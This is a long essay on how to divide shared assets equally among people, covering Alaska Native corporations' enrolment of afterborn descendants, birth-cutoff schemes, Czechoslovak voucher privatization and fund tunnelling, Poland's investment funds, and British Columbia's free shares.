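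Open enrolment raised some families' stakes and reduced others', depending on how many children they had. Calista's total number of shares grew by a factor of 3.1, so a family that started with 100 shares needed about 212 new ones to keep the same percentage of the total. If an original shareholder had three enrolled children, the family's combined stake grew, while an original shareholder with no descendants lost two-thirds of their stake. Open enrolment therefore moves ownership from small families to large ones and, within each family, from the old to the young.

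Opponents of issuing new shares have a good argument where the original shareholders gave something up. Afognak, a village corporation with roots around Kodiak, was paying about $20,000 a year on 100 shares in 2021. Godfrey, a former board member, told Alaska Public Media that it could pay this much because the first shareholders had left their timber earnings in the company, while cousins in another village spent theirs on boats and outboard motors. He opposed new shares even though he was born too late to receive the original ones. Some elders in villages with few jobs also budget around their dividends.

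Supporters reply that a Native corporation exists to keep a people connected to its land. Joe Nelson, who chaired Sealaska's board, called the worry about dilution "a very Western, normal corporation way of thinking". Some of the afterborn say they care more about having a vote than about money. Hallie Bissett had inherited only three shares in Cook Inlet Region. The shares sometimes brought her $20 a quarter, but they also allowed her to win a seat on the corporation's board.

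When Sealaska admitted descendants, it gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares each to offset some of the dilution. Other corporations have issued fewer shares to newcomers. Suppose a company has 1,000 holders with 100 shares each and admits another 1,000 people. The existing holders' stake falls by half if each newcomer gets 100 shares, but by only a sixth if each gets 20, as at Bristol Bay. The smaller grant makes a yes vote easier to win, but it leaves the afterborn with a fifth as many shares as their parents had.

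In BBNC's surveys, support for opening the list rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024, though the size of the rise is approximate because the questions and methods changed. Half of those asked in 2014 said their support depended on their dividends being safe, which suggests that the terms still mattered a great deal. Opening the list won 80% of the vote at Bering Straits, BSNC told its shareholders, although new shares there carry full votes and the board expected the number of shareholders to triple within five years.

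BBNC's explanation is that most of its shareholders now hold inherited or donated shares, and many of them have relatives with none. This is plausible, since the vote became winnable as the people who had received the original shares became a minority, which took more than half a century.

### Birth cutoffs in Bolivia, Britain and the United States

Bolivia included only adults. In the mid-1990s the government sold half of several large state companies to foreign investors and set aside most of the other half for Bolivians who were 21 or over at the end of 1995. A fund kept the shares instead of handing them out, and was to pay each eligible person a yearly pension, the Bonosol, from the age of 65.

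A closed list suited this design because the fund could run down its assets as the group died out. The youngest members would turn 65 in 2039. Bolivians aged 20 or younger in 1995, and anyone born after that, would never receive the pension. The Bonosol paid about $248 in 1997. A new government then replaced it with a smaller payment, and a later government restored it. In 2008 Bolivia moved to the Renta Dignidad, a pension for everyone over 60 that has no birth cutoff and is funded largely by taxes on oil and gas.

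Under Britain's Child Trust Fund, each child born from 1 September 2002 to 2 January 2011 could get a government deposit, originally £250 or £500 depending on family income, in an account locked until age 18. A new government then ended the deposits to save money. Children born later could have a tax-free savings account, but the state put nothing into it. The trust fund accounts began to mature in 2020, and hundreds of thousands of young adults have not claimed theirs.

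The United States adopted a similar window in 2025, when it passed the law that created Trump Accounts. The government deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by age 18, which is roughly what a child misses by being born on 31 December 2024 instead of the next day. The technology executive Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $250 to each of some 25 million older children, which narrows the gap for those who receive it. Children born in 2029 will get the government deposit only if Congress passes another law.

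In both the British and the American schemes, the money for each new child comes from the government's budget. Existing account holders lose nothing when the list grows, so they have no reason to oppose newcomers, whereas some Alaska Native shareholders oppose adding people to theirs. But a government can close the list as soon as it wants the money for something else.

### Paying more for longer residence

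A 1980 Alaska law promised every adult resident a payment from the state's oil fund, which is separate from the Native corporations. Each would get $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, up to $1,050. Two residents who had arrived in 1978, the Zobels, sued.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), seven of the nine justices held that the plan violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. An eighth, Justice O'Connor, agreed that the plan was invalid but did not join their opinion. A law that treats people differently usually survives if the distinction rationally serves a legitimate purpose. The Court found that Alaska's plan failed even this lenient test, and it went through the state's three reasons in turn:

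- Alaska wanted to encourage people to stay. The Court answered that money for the 21 years before 1980 could not influence anyone's behaviour in those years, and that newcomers were the residents most likely to leave.
- The state also wanted careful management of the fund. If residents expected to share equally with a much larger future population, it argued, they would press for risky investments and fast drilling now. The Court replied that this, too, could not justify paying for years already past.
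- The last aim was to reward residents for what they had contributed. The Court held that this was not a legitimate purpose at all, because a state could then set tuition fees, taxes or access to public jobs by length of residence and divide its citizens into permanent classes.

Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter in *Zobel v. Williams*, thought Alaska had better reason than perhaps any other state to recognize residents' past contributions. He considered the plan rational and believed judges had no business imposing their own economic policy.

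The majority's answers to the first two reasons are hard to fault. The dissent is stronger on the third, since governments often reward past service, as with veterans' pensions. But years of residence are a poor measure of service. Under the plan, someone who moved to Alaska in 1960 would have received $100 more than someone born there in 1962, whatever either had done. One state legislator pointed out that Alaska could not have built its pipeline without newcomers.

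The Court did not decide whether a state could count only years of residence after such a law took effect. Alaska switched to equal payments. The case still matters to its lawmakers, and the Alaska Legislature's *Zobel v. Williams* (2025) is a brief on it for the House Judiciary Committee.

Latvia did roughly what the Court had forbidden Alaska to do. When it privatized state property in the 1990s, it gave residents one certificate for each year they had lived in the country. People who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation of 1940, and their descendants, got 15 more. A 40-year-old from such a family who had always lived in Latvia would get 55 certificates, while a neighbour who had moved from Russia 15 years earlier would get 15. Children got few because they had lived in Latvia for only a short time.

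The Latvian rule makes some sense as compensation, since older residents had spent their working lives building up the property and many pre-war families had lost theirs. But it did not distribute equal shares, and it attached an economic penalty to a dispute over who belonged to the country. Governments can compensate particular losses separately and still divide the rest equally.

### The options and their costs

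The village with the $10 million mine, where each of 1,000 people starts with one share, can serve to compare the options. Suppose that it has 12 births and 12 deaths a year and that the mine's value never changes. After 25 years, the rules below lead to these results:

| Rule | Value of an original share | Afterborn with no share except by inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | $10,000 | about 300 |
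| Window open for five more years of births | about $9,430 | about 240 |
| A new share at every birth, which heirs can inherit | about $7,690 | none |
| A new share at every birth, with all shares ending at death | $10,000 | none |
| 300 shares reserved at the start | about $7,690 from the first day | none until the reserve runs out |

**A single date** costs existing holders nothing. If the date has already passed when the government announces it, as with Alaska's use of the 1970 census, nobody can have a child or move to qualify. People can still lie about where they were or when they were born, but only once. If the date is in the future, families have a reason to arrive before it and to misreport births that fall just after it. Tranches are a series of single dates, and all but the first are usually in the future.

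**A window** takes little from existing holders because it admits few people. It moves the unfairness to a later birth date rather than removing it, and it gives parents near either end a reason to shift or misdate a birth. A short window is useful mainly for correcting the list. Bering Straits expected fewer than 30 people who had missed the original enrolment to be eligible, according to its *Shareholder Resolution* (2025), so admitting them takes almost nothing from existing holders.

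**Continuing admission** covers everyone, but how much it dilutes existing shares depends on what happens when a holder dies. If heirs inherit the shares, the number of shares keeps growing, and in the village an original share falls to half its value after about 83 years. If every share ends at death, the number of shares stays at 1,000, but parents can't leave theirs to their children.

Several Alaskan corporations combine the two by cancelling only the new shares at death. BSNC told its shareholders that these cancellations would offset some of the growth. The cancellations will have little effect for several decades because most new holders are young. In the village, the total would still be about 1,300 shares after 25 years. Much later, it would level off at 2,000 instead of rising without limit.

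Continuing admission also brings a small reward for each birth. At recent rates, Calista's 100 shares bring a child about $400 a year, which gives parents a good reason to enrol their children but little reason to have more. Calista admitted 830 people in autumn 2025, more than 100 of them under a year old (Kasayulie 2025, *Board Message*). Migration is a bigger worry where residence is enough to qualify, since moving to the village would bring a newcomer thousands of dollars at once. Lists based on descent avoid this, but they exclude neighbours who have lived in a place for decades.

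Staff must also check every application for as long as the list stays open. A person can enrol for new shares in only one regional corporation, so staff at Bristol Bay must confirm that applicants hold no such shares in another. Thousands of people applied, and the checks have taken longer than the eight weeks the corporation first expected (BBNC, 2026). Because people can also join the list through adoption, the corporations count only those adopted before the age of 18.

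**Reserved shares** reduce existing holders' portions at the start, before anyone thinks of the full amount as their own. Planners have to guess the number of births and need trustees to vote the reserved shares and manage their dividends. If births exceed the forecast, the reserve runs out before the last children receive shares. Bering Straits has set aside money in a similar way. It recently added $7.5 million to a fund that will help support payouts as new shareholders join, bringing the total to about $95 million, according to BSNC's *Beringia Settlement Trust Announces 2026 Shareholder and Elder Distributions* (2026).

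Alaska's experience suggests that the founding rules should settle how to treat people born after the cutoff. Congress reserved no shares for them in 1971, and later left existing shareholders to decide whether to dilute their own holdings by including them. Eight regional corporations eventually agreed, but someone born in January 1972 in the Bristol Bay region was 53 by the time of the vote, and was then offered 20 shares.

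## Turning vouchers into shares: investment funds in Czechoslovakia and Poland

Everyone on the Alaska Native roll received shares in particular corporations, so officials only had to enter names in a register. But in 1992 Czechoslovakia had about 1,500 companies to divide among 8.6 million people, so the government gave people points to bid for shares in the companies they wanted. Unlike in Russia, insiders got no reserved stakes, so outsiders could take control. Most citizens handed their points to investment funds, whose managers gained much of the control over the companies.

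### Bidding with points

*Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) analysed the bids for all 1,491 companies in the first of two waves of voucher privatization. Anyone, Czechoslovak or foreign, could propose how to privatize a company, and the average company attracted 3.8 competing plans. The shares set aside for vouchers had a book value of 300 billion crowns, or about $11 billion. Any adult citizen living in the country could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, just under a third of the average monthly wage. The shares' book value came to about 35,000 crowns per booklet.

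In the first round, from 18 May to 8 June 1992, the officials offered every company's shares at 100 points for three. They then compared the bids for each company with its supply of shares.

- If bidders asked for fewer shares than the company offered, they all got what they asked for. The rest went into the next round at a lower price.
- If they asked for up to 25% too many, individuals got their full order and the funds divided what was left, provided that each fund got at least 80% of its order.
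- Otherwise nobody got any shares. The officials returned the points and raised the price.

To set the new price, the officials assumed that investors would bid the same total number of points for a company regardless of its share price. They could then multiply the old price by the ratio of shares bid for to shares available.

Suppose a glassworks offers 100,000 shares at the opening price of 33.3 points, and bidders ask for 250,000. The officials return all the points and raise the price 2.5 times, to 83.3 points. A whole booklet, which would have bought 30 shares at the opening price, would now buy 12. Some bidders leave, and in the second round individuals ask for 40,000 shares and funds for 70,000. The total is only 10% too high, so the sale goes ahead. Individuals get all 40,000 of their shares, and the funds get the remaining 60,000, or 86% of their order. If individuals had asked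 for 70,000 and funds for 40,000, the funds would have received only 75% of their order, and the glassworks would have gone to a third round.

If bidders had asked for only 40,000 shares at the start, they would have received them all, and the price of the other 60,000 would have fallen to about 13 points.

In practice the officials relied heavily on intuition. After the second round they cut the price of persistently unpopular companies to about one point a share. Bidders rushed in, many large companies suddenly had too many bids, and few shares changed hands in the third round. Before the fifth and last round, the officials urged investors in oversubscribed companies to repeat their bids and promised to set prices at which everyone would get something. Svejnar and Singer call this "brute force", and their figures show how the rounds went:

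| Round | Average price of a share (points) | Part of all shares sold | Companies with too many bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 30.0% | 469 |
| 2 | 43.9 | 25.9% | 513 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 10.8% | 508 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 12.4% | 369 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 13.7% | 157 |

By the end, bidders had bought almost 93% of the shares and had fewer than 2% of their points left, though fewer than a fifth of the companies had sold every share. Funds spent their points faster than individuals did. The average share cost less than a third as many points in the last round as in the second, so bidders who waited could get more shares for their points, although many of the cheap late shares were in companies that other bidders had passed over.

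The prices were fairly sensible. Filer and Hanousek (1997) used later stock market prices as a measure of what the shares were worth. After two or three adjustments, the price in points predicted the market price so well that adding published information about the company did not improve the prediction, except for the smallest issues. Citizens who could not read a balance sheet therefore had a reasonable guide to value by the middle of the process, but most of them had already given their points to a fund.

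### How the funds collected the points

The Czechoslovak government had not planned on investment funds. In *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, a lecture from early 1992, Kyn (1992) recalls that the government "rather naively" expected every citizen to act as a stockbroker. The economist Jan Svejnar had proposed that the state create perhaps ten funds, divide the companies equally among them, and give every citizen equal shares in each fund. The government chose direct bidding instead, and private funds emerged spontaneously.

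Fewer than a million people had registered by the end of 1991, the original deadline. In mid-January a company called Harvard Capital and Consulting began advertising a guarantee. It promised that one year after the first wave ended, it would pay anyone who wanted to leave its fund 10,350 crowns or the market price of their holding, whichever was higher. The guaranteed minimum was about ten times the price of a booklet. Other funds followed with guarantees of 15,000 crowns, 20,000 crowns or more. Long queues formed and registration offices ran out of forms. The government had expected 2 to 4 million participants, but in the second half of February the number passed 8 million.

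The company's founder, Viktor Kožený, had graduated from Harvard University in 1989 and named the company after it. Fortunato's *Czech Finance Group Using Harvard Name* reports that the university said it had no connection with the company and that the name was misleading people. The Czech privatization minister, Tomáš Ježek, suspected the company of hoarding booklets to resell them and threatened to take away the licence of any fund that did so. Kyn, who wanted the government to allow free trade in booklets, replied that officials had simply printed too few forms.

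The tenfold return was less generous than it sounded, because the booklet was so cheap. Kyn estimated that a booklet's contents would be worth about 14,000 crowns on the market, which is more than Harvard had guaranteed. He put the chance that they would be worth less than 10,000 crowns at about 8%, and less than 15,000 at 63%. Funds with the higher guarantees might therefore have to sell shares to pay people who left, which would push prices down and give members of other funds a reason to leave too. Kyn based these probabilities on his own guesses about growth and interest rates, and the average outcome was better than he expected. Radio Prague International's *Thirty years later, was voucher privatisation a good decision?* puts the average participant's net gain in the tens of thousands of crowns. Members of badly run funds could do much worse. In 2010 a Prague court convicted Kožený in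 absentia of defrauding the Harvard funds' shareholders.

The 434 funds in the first wave collected 72% of all points. According to Svejnar and Singer, the 13 largest had 56% of the funds' points, or about 40% of all points in the country. Control was even more concentrated, because one founder could run several funds. *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová 2020) cites a calculation that the ten largest founders collected 67% of the points given to funds, which is almost half of all points. Harvard was second among the five largest funds listed in *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance in the Czech Republic* (Fitzsimmons 2002), and the other four belonged to three banks and an insurance company.

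The federation split on 1 January 1993, and only the Czech Republic held the second wave as planned. Funds collected 63.5% of the points there, and the ten largest funds' share of the points collected by funds fell to 35%. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that more than 80% of Czech adults had become shareholders by the time bidding ended in November 1994.

### How tunnelling worked

Citizens who gave their points to a fund owned it but did not run it. *Voucher funds in transitional economies* (Anderson, 1994) explains that a separate management company ran the fund under a contract that set the company's fee. The fund's founder typically owned this company. The law capped the fee at 2% of the fund's value and barred one management company's funds from together holding more than 20% of any firm.

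Suppose a fund holds 20% of a toolmaker, and the other shareholders are thousands of people who never come to meetings. The owner of the fund's management company gets his candidates onto the toolmaker's board. The board then sells a warehouse worth 50 million crowns for 10 million to a private firm that he also owns. The toolmaker loses 40 million, of which the fund's members bear 8 million and the other shareholders 32 million. The manager's yearly fee falls by 2% of 8 million, or 160,000 crowns, but his private firm gains 40 million.

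If he had instead raised the toolmaker's value by 40 million crowns, his fee would have risen by 160,000 crowns a year, and he would have needed 250 years to earn 40 million crowns from the increase.

He can then tunnel the fund itself by having it sell its stake in the toolmaker to his private firm at a fraction of the market price. The fund's members bear the whole loss.

David Ellerman worked at the World Bank while it was promoting voucher funds. In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds* (2017), he recalls being one of its few open dissenters and says his critique circulated for years before the Bank let him publish it. His main point, as Šuterová summarizes it, was that reformers expected the funds to restructure companies, but because of the 20% limit, at least 80% of any gain went to other shareholders. Ellerman also thought the funds had a worse control problem than the companies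 they were supposed to fix.

Selling a warehouse for a fifth of its value looks like theft, but this was difficult to prove in court. *Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta and Shleifer, 2000) discusses two principles that courts apply to such deals. The duty of care requires directors to take reasonable care over a decision, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Courts in civil law countries, where judges work mainly from written codes, are more likely to let such deals stand. Šuterová explains that courts in these systems value predictability, so a manager who kept to the letter of the law could defend a plainly unfair deal. This can only be part of the explanation, because the cases *Tunneling* analyses come from France, Belgium and Italy, which also had civil law.

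The Czech Republic also had no independent securities commission to police the market until 1998, although companies began issuing the first wave's shares in May 1993. Parliament also tightened the law on funds in 1998. Šuterová found that from about that year most funds' share prices became less volatile and generally did better, perhaps because investors trusted the funds more.

Many of the banks that founded the largest funds also lent to the companies in which those funds held shares. This gave them a reason to keep lending to a failing company when an ordinary lender would have stopped and demanded its money back. Fitzsimmons reviewed the debate and concluded that bank-run funds still did their companies some good on balance, partly because credit was so scarce. The state had kept large stakes in the main banks, so it still had influence over companies it had just given away. *State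 Ownership and Control in the Czech Republic* (Kočenda and Hanousek, 2009) compares the state's position to the top of a corporate pyramid.

Easy credit gave the people who controlled firms another way to extract money. In *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, Cull, Matesova and Shirley found evidence of both asset stripping and looting in a new data set on privatized Czech firms. In looting, a firm's controllers borrow heavily with no intention of repaying and spend the loans on themselves. If the toolmaker borrows 100 million crowns, passes the money to the manager's private firm and goes bankrupt, the bank bears most of the loss. If the state owns half of the bank, taxpayers bear half of the bank's loss.

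Whether tunnelling was common is still disputed. Šuterová tested 149 funds, using daily prices from October 1993 to December 1999. Her model predicts each fund's return from the return on the Prague market. If managers were stealing from a fund, it should do worse than the market. She found that 27 of the funds had been involved in fraud. The model did not fit 40% of these, compared with 15% of the others. Most of the funds followed the market, and she concludes that tunnelling was the exception.

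The test detects theft from funds much better than theft from companies. If managers strip assets from companies across the market, the market index falls along with the funds, so the funds look normal. The sample also leaves out funds that never traded publicly or for which Šuterová had no prices. Even so, 27 of the 149 funds, or 18%, is a high rate of fraud among institutions that held most of the public's shares. But her results count against the popular Czech belief that every fund was tunnelled.

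### Did concentrated ownership help companies?

Reformers had wanted funds because a company with a million small shareholders has nobody to discipline its managers. The Czech experience looked like a good test of whether large shareholders improve a company's performance. In most countries, well-run companies may attract large investors, so it is hard to tell whether concentrated ownership causes good results or follows from them. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov argue that mass privatization changed ownership so quickly that a company's characteristics had limited influence on who came to own it. They compared 706 Czech firms from 1992 to 1997. Firms with more concentrated ownership had higher profits and output per worker, though Claessens and Djankov call the findings only weakly robust.

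Their assumption is open to doubt. In Svejnar and Singer's data, both funds and individuals bid much more in the first round for companies with high profits and little debt. Funds then spent 1993 and early 1994 selling small stakes and building up larger ones, and they presumably kept the companies they thought most promising. Some of the link between concentrated ownership and profit may therefore come from investors picking good companies.

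Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2004), in *Ownership, Control and Corporate Performance After Large-Scale Privatization*, tried to remove this effect by tracking how each company changed over time, which cancels out lasting differences between good and bad companies. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that influenced who became the owner but should not have affected performance in any other way. They found that few types of private owner improved performance. Kočenda (2003), in *Performance of Czech voucher-privatized firms*, likewise found no clear effect from changes in ownership.

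*Ownership and Firm Performance After Large-Scale Privatization* covered nearly all the medium and large Czech firms that went through privatization. It found that firms with a large foreign owner raised both sales and profits. Firms with domestic private owners reduced their sales and their labour costs without increasing profits, and did no better than firms that stayed with the state. Overall, firms with more concentrated ownership still performed better.

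These results conflict less than they seem to, because the funds concentrated control without concentrating ownership. A foreign manufacturer that bought 60% of the toolmaker would bear 60% of any loss it caused, while a fund manager could dominate the same company without owning any shares in it. It is plausible that large owners helped companies when their own money was at stake, and that fund managers mostly had too little at stake to help. The World Bank's *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997) concluded that Czech and Russian funds had either failed to make their companies more valuable or not passed the gains on to their members, and that dividends were extremely low.

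### Poland's state-created funds

Poland adopted a plan close to the one Czechoslovakia had rejected. The state created 15 National Investment Funds and gave them 60% of the shares in 512 medium and large companies. Each company had a lead fund that held 33% of its shares, and the other 14 funds split 27%. Employees received up to 15%, and the treasury kept the rest. Every adult could buy one certificate for 20 zlotys and later exchange it for one share in each of the 15 funds.

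Poles didn't have to bid, choose a fund or rely on advertisements. Everyone who kept a certificate until the exchange owned the same small piece of all 512 companies, which was closer to an equal division than Czechoslovak bidding could produce. The funds held a majority, so control didn't pass to insiders as it did in Russia. Each company also had one shareholder large enough to replace a bad manager.

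The main drawback of Poland's program was delay. Parliament passed the law in 1993, but citizens could not collect their certificates until November 1995. Many companies deteriorated in the meantime, because nobody knew who the new owners would be and managers could take advantage of the uncertainty. By November 1995, the Czech Republic had finished both of its waves, which covered about three times as many companies.

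The funds were also expensive to run. The state hired outside managers, many of them partnerships of Polish and foreign banks and consultants. They were owed a fixed annual fee however badly the fund's companies did. They could also earn 1% of the fund's shares for each year of service and another 5% at the end, for a total of 15% over ten years.

This pay tied managers more closely to the value of their fund than the Czech fee did. If a Polish lead fund raised the value of a company by 40 million, its 33% stake would gain 13.2 million, and a manager with 15% of the fund would eventually get about 2 million of that. This is much more than 160,000 a year for the first few years, but far less than the 40 million the manager could gain by tunnelling. Pay alone therefore can't explain why Poland avoided the worst of the Czech experience.

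Supervision is a more likely explanation. Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer's *Coase versus the Coasians* compares the two countries' stock markets in the 1990s. Poland had a highly motivated regulator that enforced securities law strictly, and its market grew rapidly. The Czech government left enforcement mostly to the courts, and its market stagnated. Euromoney's *Why Poland wins* reports that Polish companies were raising $1 billion a year by selling new shares while Czech companies raised nothing. A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of a regulator, and Poland had also put far fewer companies on the market at once, which must have made them easier to supervise. But the difference fits the Czech pattern of tunneling, since investors have little reason to buy new shares from a company whose controllers may tunnel the proceeds.

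Ownership of the Polish funds did not stay equal for long. Certificates and fund shares were freely tradable, and most citizens sold. Within a few years, banks and other financial institutions, some of them foreign, held controlling blocks in many of the funds. *Secondary Privatization in Poland (Part II)* (Błaszczyk, Górzyński and colleagues, 2001) calls this later change in ownership "secondary privatization". The state's design protected citizens from dishonest fund founders while they held their shares, but it did not persuade most of them to keep the shares.

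### Choices for anyone who uses funds

Under open entry, private advertising brought millions of people into the Czech programme whom official appeals had not reached. Dušan Tříska, the programme's chief architect, told the Los Angeles Times that "free entry and direct access were the main priorities". Licensing only a few funds produces less enthusiasm but gives the regulator fewer managers to watch. A government could also leave entry open and restrict what funds may promise. A fund that guaranteed 10,350 crowns to each of 500,000 members could owe them about 5.2 billion crowns. A regulator can ask where that money would come from before the fund advertises.

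Fee rules do little to discourage tunnelling. In the toolmaker example, honest work that raised the company's value by 40 million crowns would bring the fund's members 8 million. Even if the manager could take all 8 million as his fee, he would earn 32 million less than by tunnelling. Limiting fees keeps costs down, and paying managers in the fund's own shares improves their incentives somewhat, but only a ban on deals between managers and the companies they control addresses the main danger.

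Raising the limit on a fund's stake from 20% to 33% or more would give its members more of the gains from restructuring. It would also give the manager more votes, which he could misuse unless members can remove him. Kyn describes how the United States dealt with this problem in 1940, after investment funds had cheated small investors in the 1920s. The law required at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent of its manager. It also limited the management contract to two years unless the directors or shareholders renewed it, and let the fund end the contract at two months' notice. But official reports in the 1960s found that few shareholders voted and that the independent directors seldom challenged managers.

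Members can also discipline a manager by leaving, if the fund must buy back their shares at the current value of its holdings. This works well when the fund can sell those holdings quickly. Shares in newly privatized companies are hard to sell, so the fund could face the kind of run that Kyn feared. A fund might start with a fixed membership and allow withdrawals only after a few years, once the market has settled. Until then, its members would depend on votes and outside supervision during the years when tunnelling is easiest.

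The timing of disclosure may be the most important choice. In 1994, Anderson wanted funds to disclose their operations and regulators to discourage self-dealing, but he also advised against unduly restrictive rules, because there was little experience with such funds and governments could add rules as problems arose. The Czech government did add rules in 1998, but they could not bring back assets that had already left the companies. Czechoslovakia had published financial data on every company before the bidding. It could also have required each fund to publish, before accepting any points, who owned its management company and which other businesses that owner had. Such a rule would have taken far less time than the two years Poland spent preparing its funds.

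## Deciding whether people may sell

People who receive an equal share may soon sell it, as most Poles did with their fund shares. A government can allow, delay or forbid such sales. British Columbia allowed them when it gave away shares in 1979. The United States began dividing tribal land among Native Americans in 1887 and made them wait 25 years before selling it. It still forbids Alaska Natives to sell their corporation shares.

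### Why people sell early

Some people sell early because they don't know what their claim is worth, but many would sell even if they did. Suppose everyone knows that a claim will pay 100 in five years. A household with urgent bills may discount the future at 40% a year, meaning it values 100 today as much as 140 a year from now. It values the claim at 100/1.4⁵, or about 19. A buyer with savings who discounts at 10% values it at 100/1.1⁵, or about 62. Both gain from a sale at any price in between.

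A household that discounts at 40% may be acting sensibly. If it owes money to a lender who charges 40%, every 19 it repays today saves it about 100 in five years, so it would be right to sell the claim for more than 19.

Distrust can have the same effect as debt. A second household might discount at only 10% but think there is a 20% chance each year that the government will cancel the claim. It would then give the claim a one-in-three chance of surviving five years and value it at about 20. A buyer with friends in the government may consider the same claim nearly safe. The price of Russia's vouchers reflected such fears, rising and falling with the reformers' political standing.

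Risk also weighs more heavily on small owners. If the claim is equally likely to pay 200 or nothing, its average payment is still 100. But a family with no other savings may prefer a much smaller, certain sum, while an investor who owns hundreds of such claims can expect the gains and losses to roughly cancel out.

The price depends on how many buyers compete and how much money they have. A trader who is the only buyer in town can offer 20, which gives the first household a gain of 1 and him a gain of 42. Several competing traders would push the price toward 62 if they had enough money, but buying 1,000 claims at that price would take 62,000. If the traders have 25,000 between them and everyone sells at once, they can pay no more than 25 for each claim. Prices are therefore likely to be lowest just after a handover, when many poor households want to sell and few people have the cash to buy.

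People may also sell because they expect their neighbours to. Suppose everyone in the village with the mine knows that a buyer with a majority would divert $400,000 a year from it to himself, as the shopkeeper did. Each remaining $10,000 share would pay $200 a year instead of $600 and be worth about $3,300. If he offers everyone $3,500 a share, a villager who expects the others to accept should accept too, even though they would all be far better off refusing. Even patient, well-informed people who don't need cash can end up selling for this reason.

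A ban on sales would make the household with the debt worse off, but it would protect the villagers from a trade that none of them would choose if they decided together. Much of the disagreement about sale rules is about which situation is more common.

### Free sale in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia gave five shares in the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation to each qualifying resident who applied. Premier Bill Bennett's conservative government had set up the company to take over forestry firms and a stake in a gas pipeline that the previous, left-wing government had bought. Bennett's government also gave the company oil and gas rights to some 2.3 million acres. In the official record of debates, the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979), Bennett said that only 60,000 of the province's 2.5 million people had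 any experience of owning shares, and that the gift would let people decide "how they want to own it or when they want to sell it".

About 2 million people, or 86% of the population, applied for the free shares, according to a May 1981 Christian Science Monitor article, *The 'privatization' of a British Columbia corporation*. Residents could also buy up to 5,000 more shares each at C$6 per share. About 128,000 buyers took 79.3 million shares for C$487.5 million, so the free shares made up about a tenth of the company.

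These purchases also reduced the value of the assets behind each free share. Four investment firms had appraised the assets, and the company paid the government $151.5 million for them (North Shore News 1979). The government took payment in 15 million shares, or about $10 of assets per share. After the company sold many more shares at $6, that value fell to a little under $7. If the appraisal was right, about a third of the value behind each free share passed to the people who could afford to buy more. The opposition thought the appraisal was too low. If so, the buyers gained even more.

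BCBusiness' *1970s* gives most of the share's price history, and The Christian Science Monitor gives the figure for 1981:

| Date | Price of one share | Value of the five free shares |
|---|---|---|
| Issue, 1979 | $6 | $30 |
| Early 1980 | $9 | $45 |
| May 1981 | about $5.25 | about $26 |
| Autumn 1982 | under $4 | under $20 |
| 1984 | under $3 | under $15 |

In 1995 the company, by then named Westar, merged every 125 old shares into one. The businessman Jim Pattison's group bought out the remaining shareholders in 1997. Columbia Basin Institute of Regional History's *The Provincial Brick* (2022) puts the price at a fraction of a penny per original share, though accounts of the price differ. The offer expired in June 2007, and the Government of British Columbia now says old certificates have no value.

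Anyone who sold in early 1980 therefore did much better than anyone who waited. Bennett's critics could fairly object to the company's design and later management, but selling early was not a mistake. A ban on sales would have forced 2 million people to keep shares in a single company that depended on wood and coal prices.

It is hard to know how many people sold, because the free shares came as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds them, and the company had no list of their owners. In May 1981 it estimated that more than 1 million people still held bearer certificates, and another 133,000 had shares in their own names. Up to half of the recipients may therefore have sold within two years. However, some parents probably kept the whole family's certificates, and the company may have counted each such family as one holder.

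About 10 million bearer shares were still in circulation, roughly as many as the government had given away, so not many had passed into large registered holdings. Five shares were also worth so little that a trip to a broker was hardly worthwhile, and many people evidently never sold. Families settling relatives' estates still ask the Columbia Basin Institute of Regional History what the certificates are worth, and the institute lists this among its most common inquiries.

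British buyers of shares in state companies sold faster in the 1980s. Tribune (1987), a left-wing Canadian newspaper opposed to privatization, reported that British Gas went from 4.5 million shareholders to 3.1 million in five months, and British Airways from 1.2 million to about 420,000 in four. These figures suggest that owners sell quickly when selling is easy and the gain is worth having, but they are a poor guide to what people do with a gift. The government had sold the shares cheaply rather than giving them away, and many people presumably bought them for a quick profit, since British Telecom's shares had risen from 50 pence to 95 as soon as trading began.

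The province tried to stop a few people from taking over the company. The Government of British Columbia's *Resource Investment Corporation Act* (1979) limited any person or group of associates to 1% of the voting shares, and pension and mutual funds to 3%. Only Canadian citizens and residents could own voting shares. If someone held too many, the company could order them to sell the excess, but had to give them at least 60 days. If they refused, it could cancel those shares and pay them the lower of the issue price and the market price.

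These rules protected control of the company, but most people with free shares could not vote. Bearer shares carried no votes, and a holder needed 100 shares, as many as twenty people received, to register as a voting member. When an opposition member proposed giving votes to everyone with free shares, the government told the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia that this would be impractical to administer. By May 1981 the company had not paid a dividend, and its president did not yet know how to pay one cheaply to a million people whose names he didn't have.

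The 1% limit also did not keep ownership spread out permanently. The Act allowed the provincial cabinet to change the percentage without going back to the legislature, and by 1997 a single group was able to buy the whole company. A former shareholder later alleged that Pattison and others had manipulated the share price and deprived other owners of a profit of about $500 million. According to Lexpert, a judge refused in 2001 to let the case proceed on behalf of all former shareholders, partly because their interests differed too much. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

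### A waiting period that Congress weakened

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, divided Native American reservations into individual parcels. According to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, the Act originally gave 160 acres to each head of household and 40 to each minor. The shares were therefore unequal, and land on one part of a reservation could be far better than on another. The purpose also differed from that of most equal-share distributions, because Congress wanted to end communal ownership and turn Native people into farmers on the white American model.

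The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. Greenwald explains in *The 1887 Dawes Act* that Congress soon began making exceptions. It allowed some owners to lease or sell early, and in 1902 it let heirs sell inherited land.

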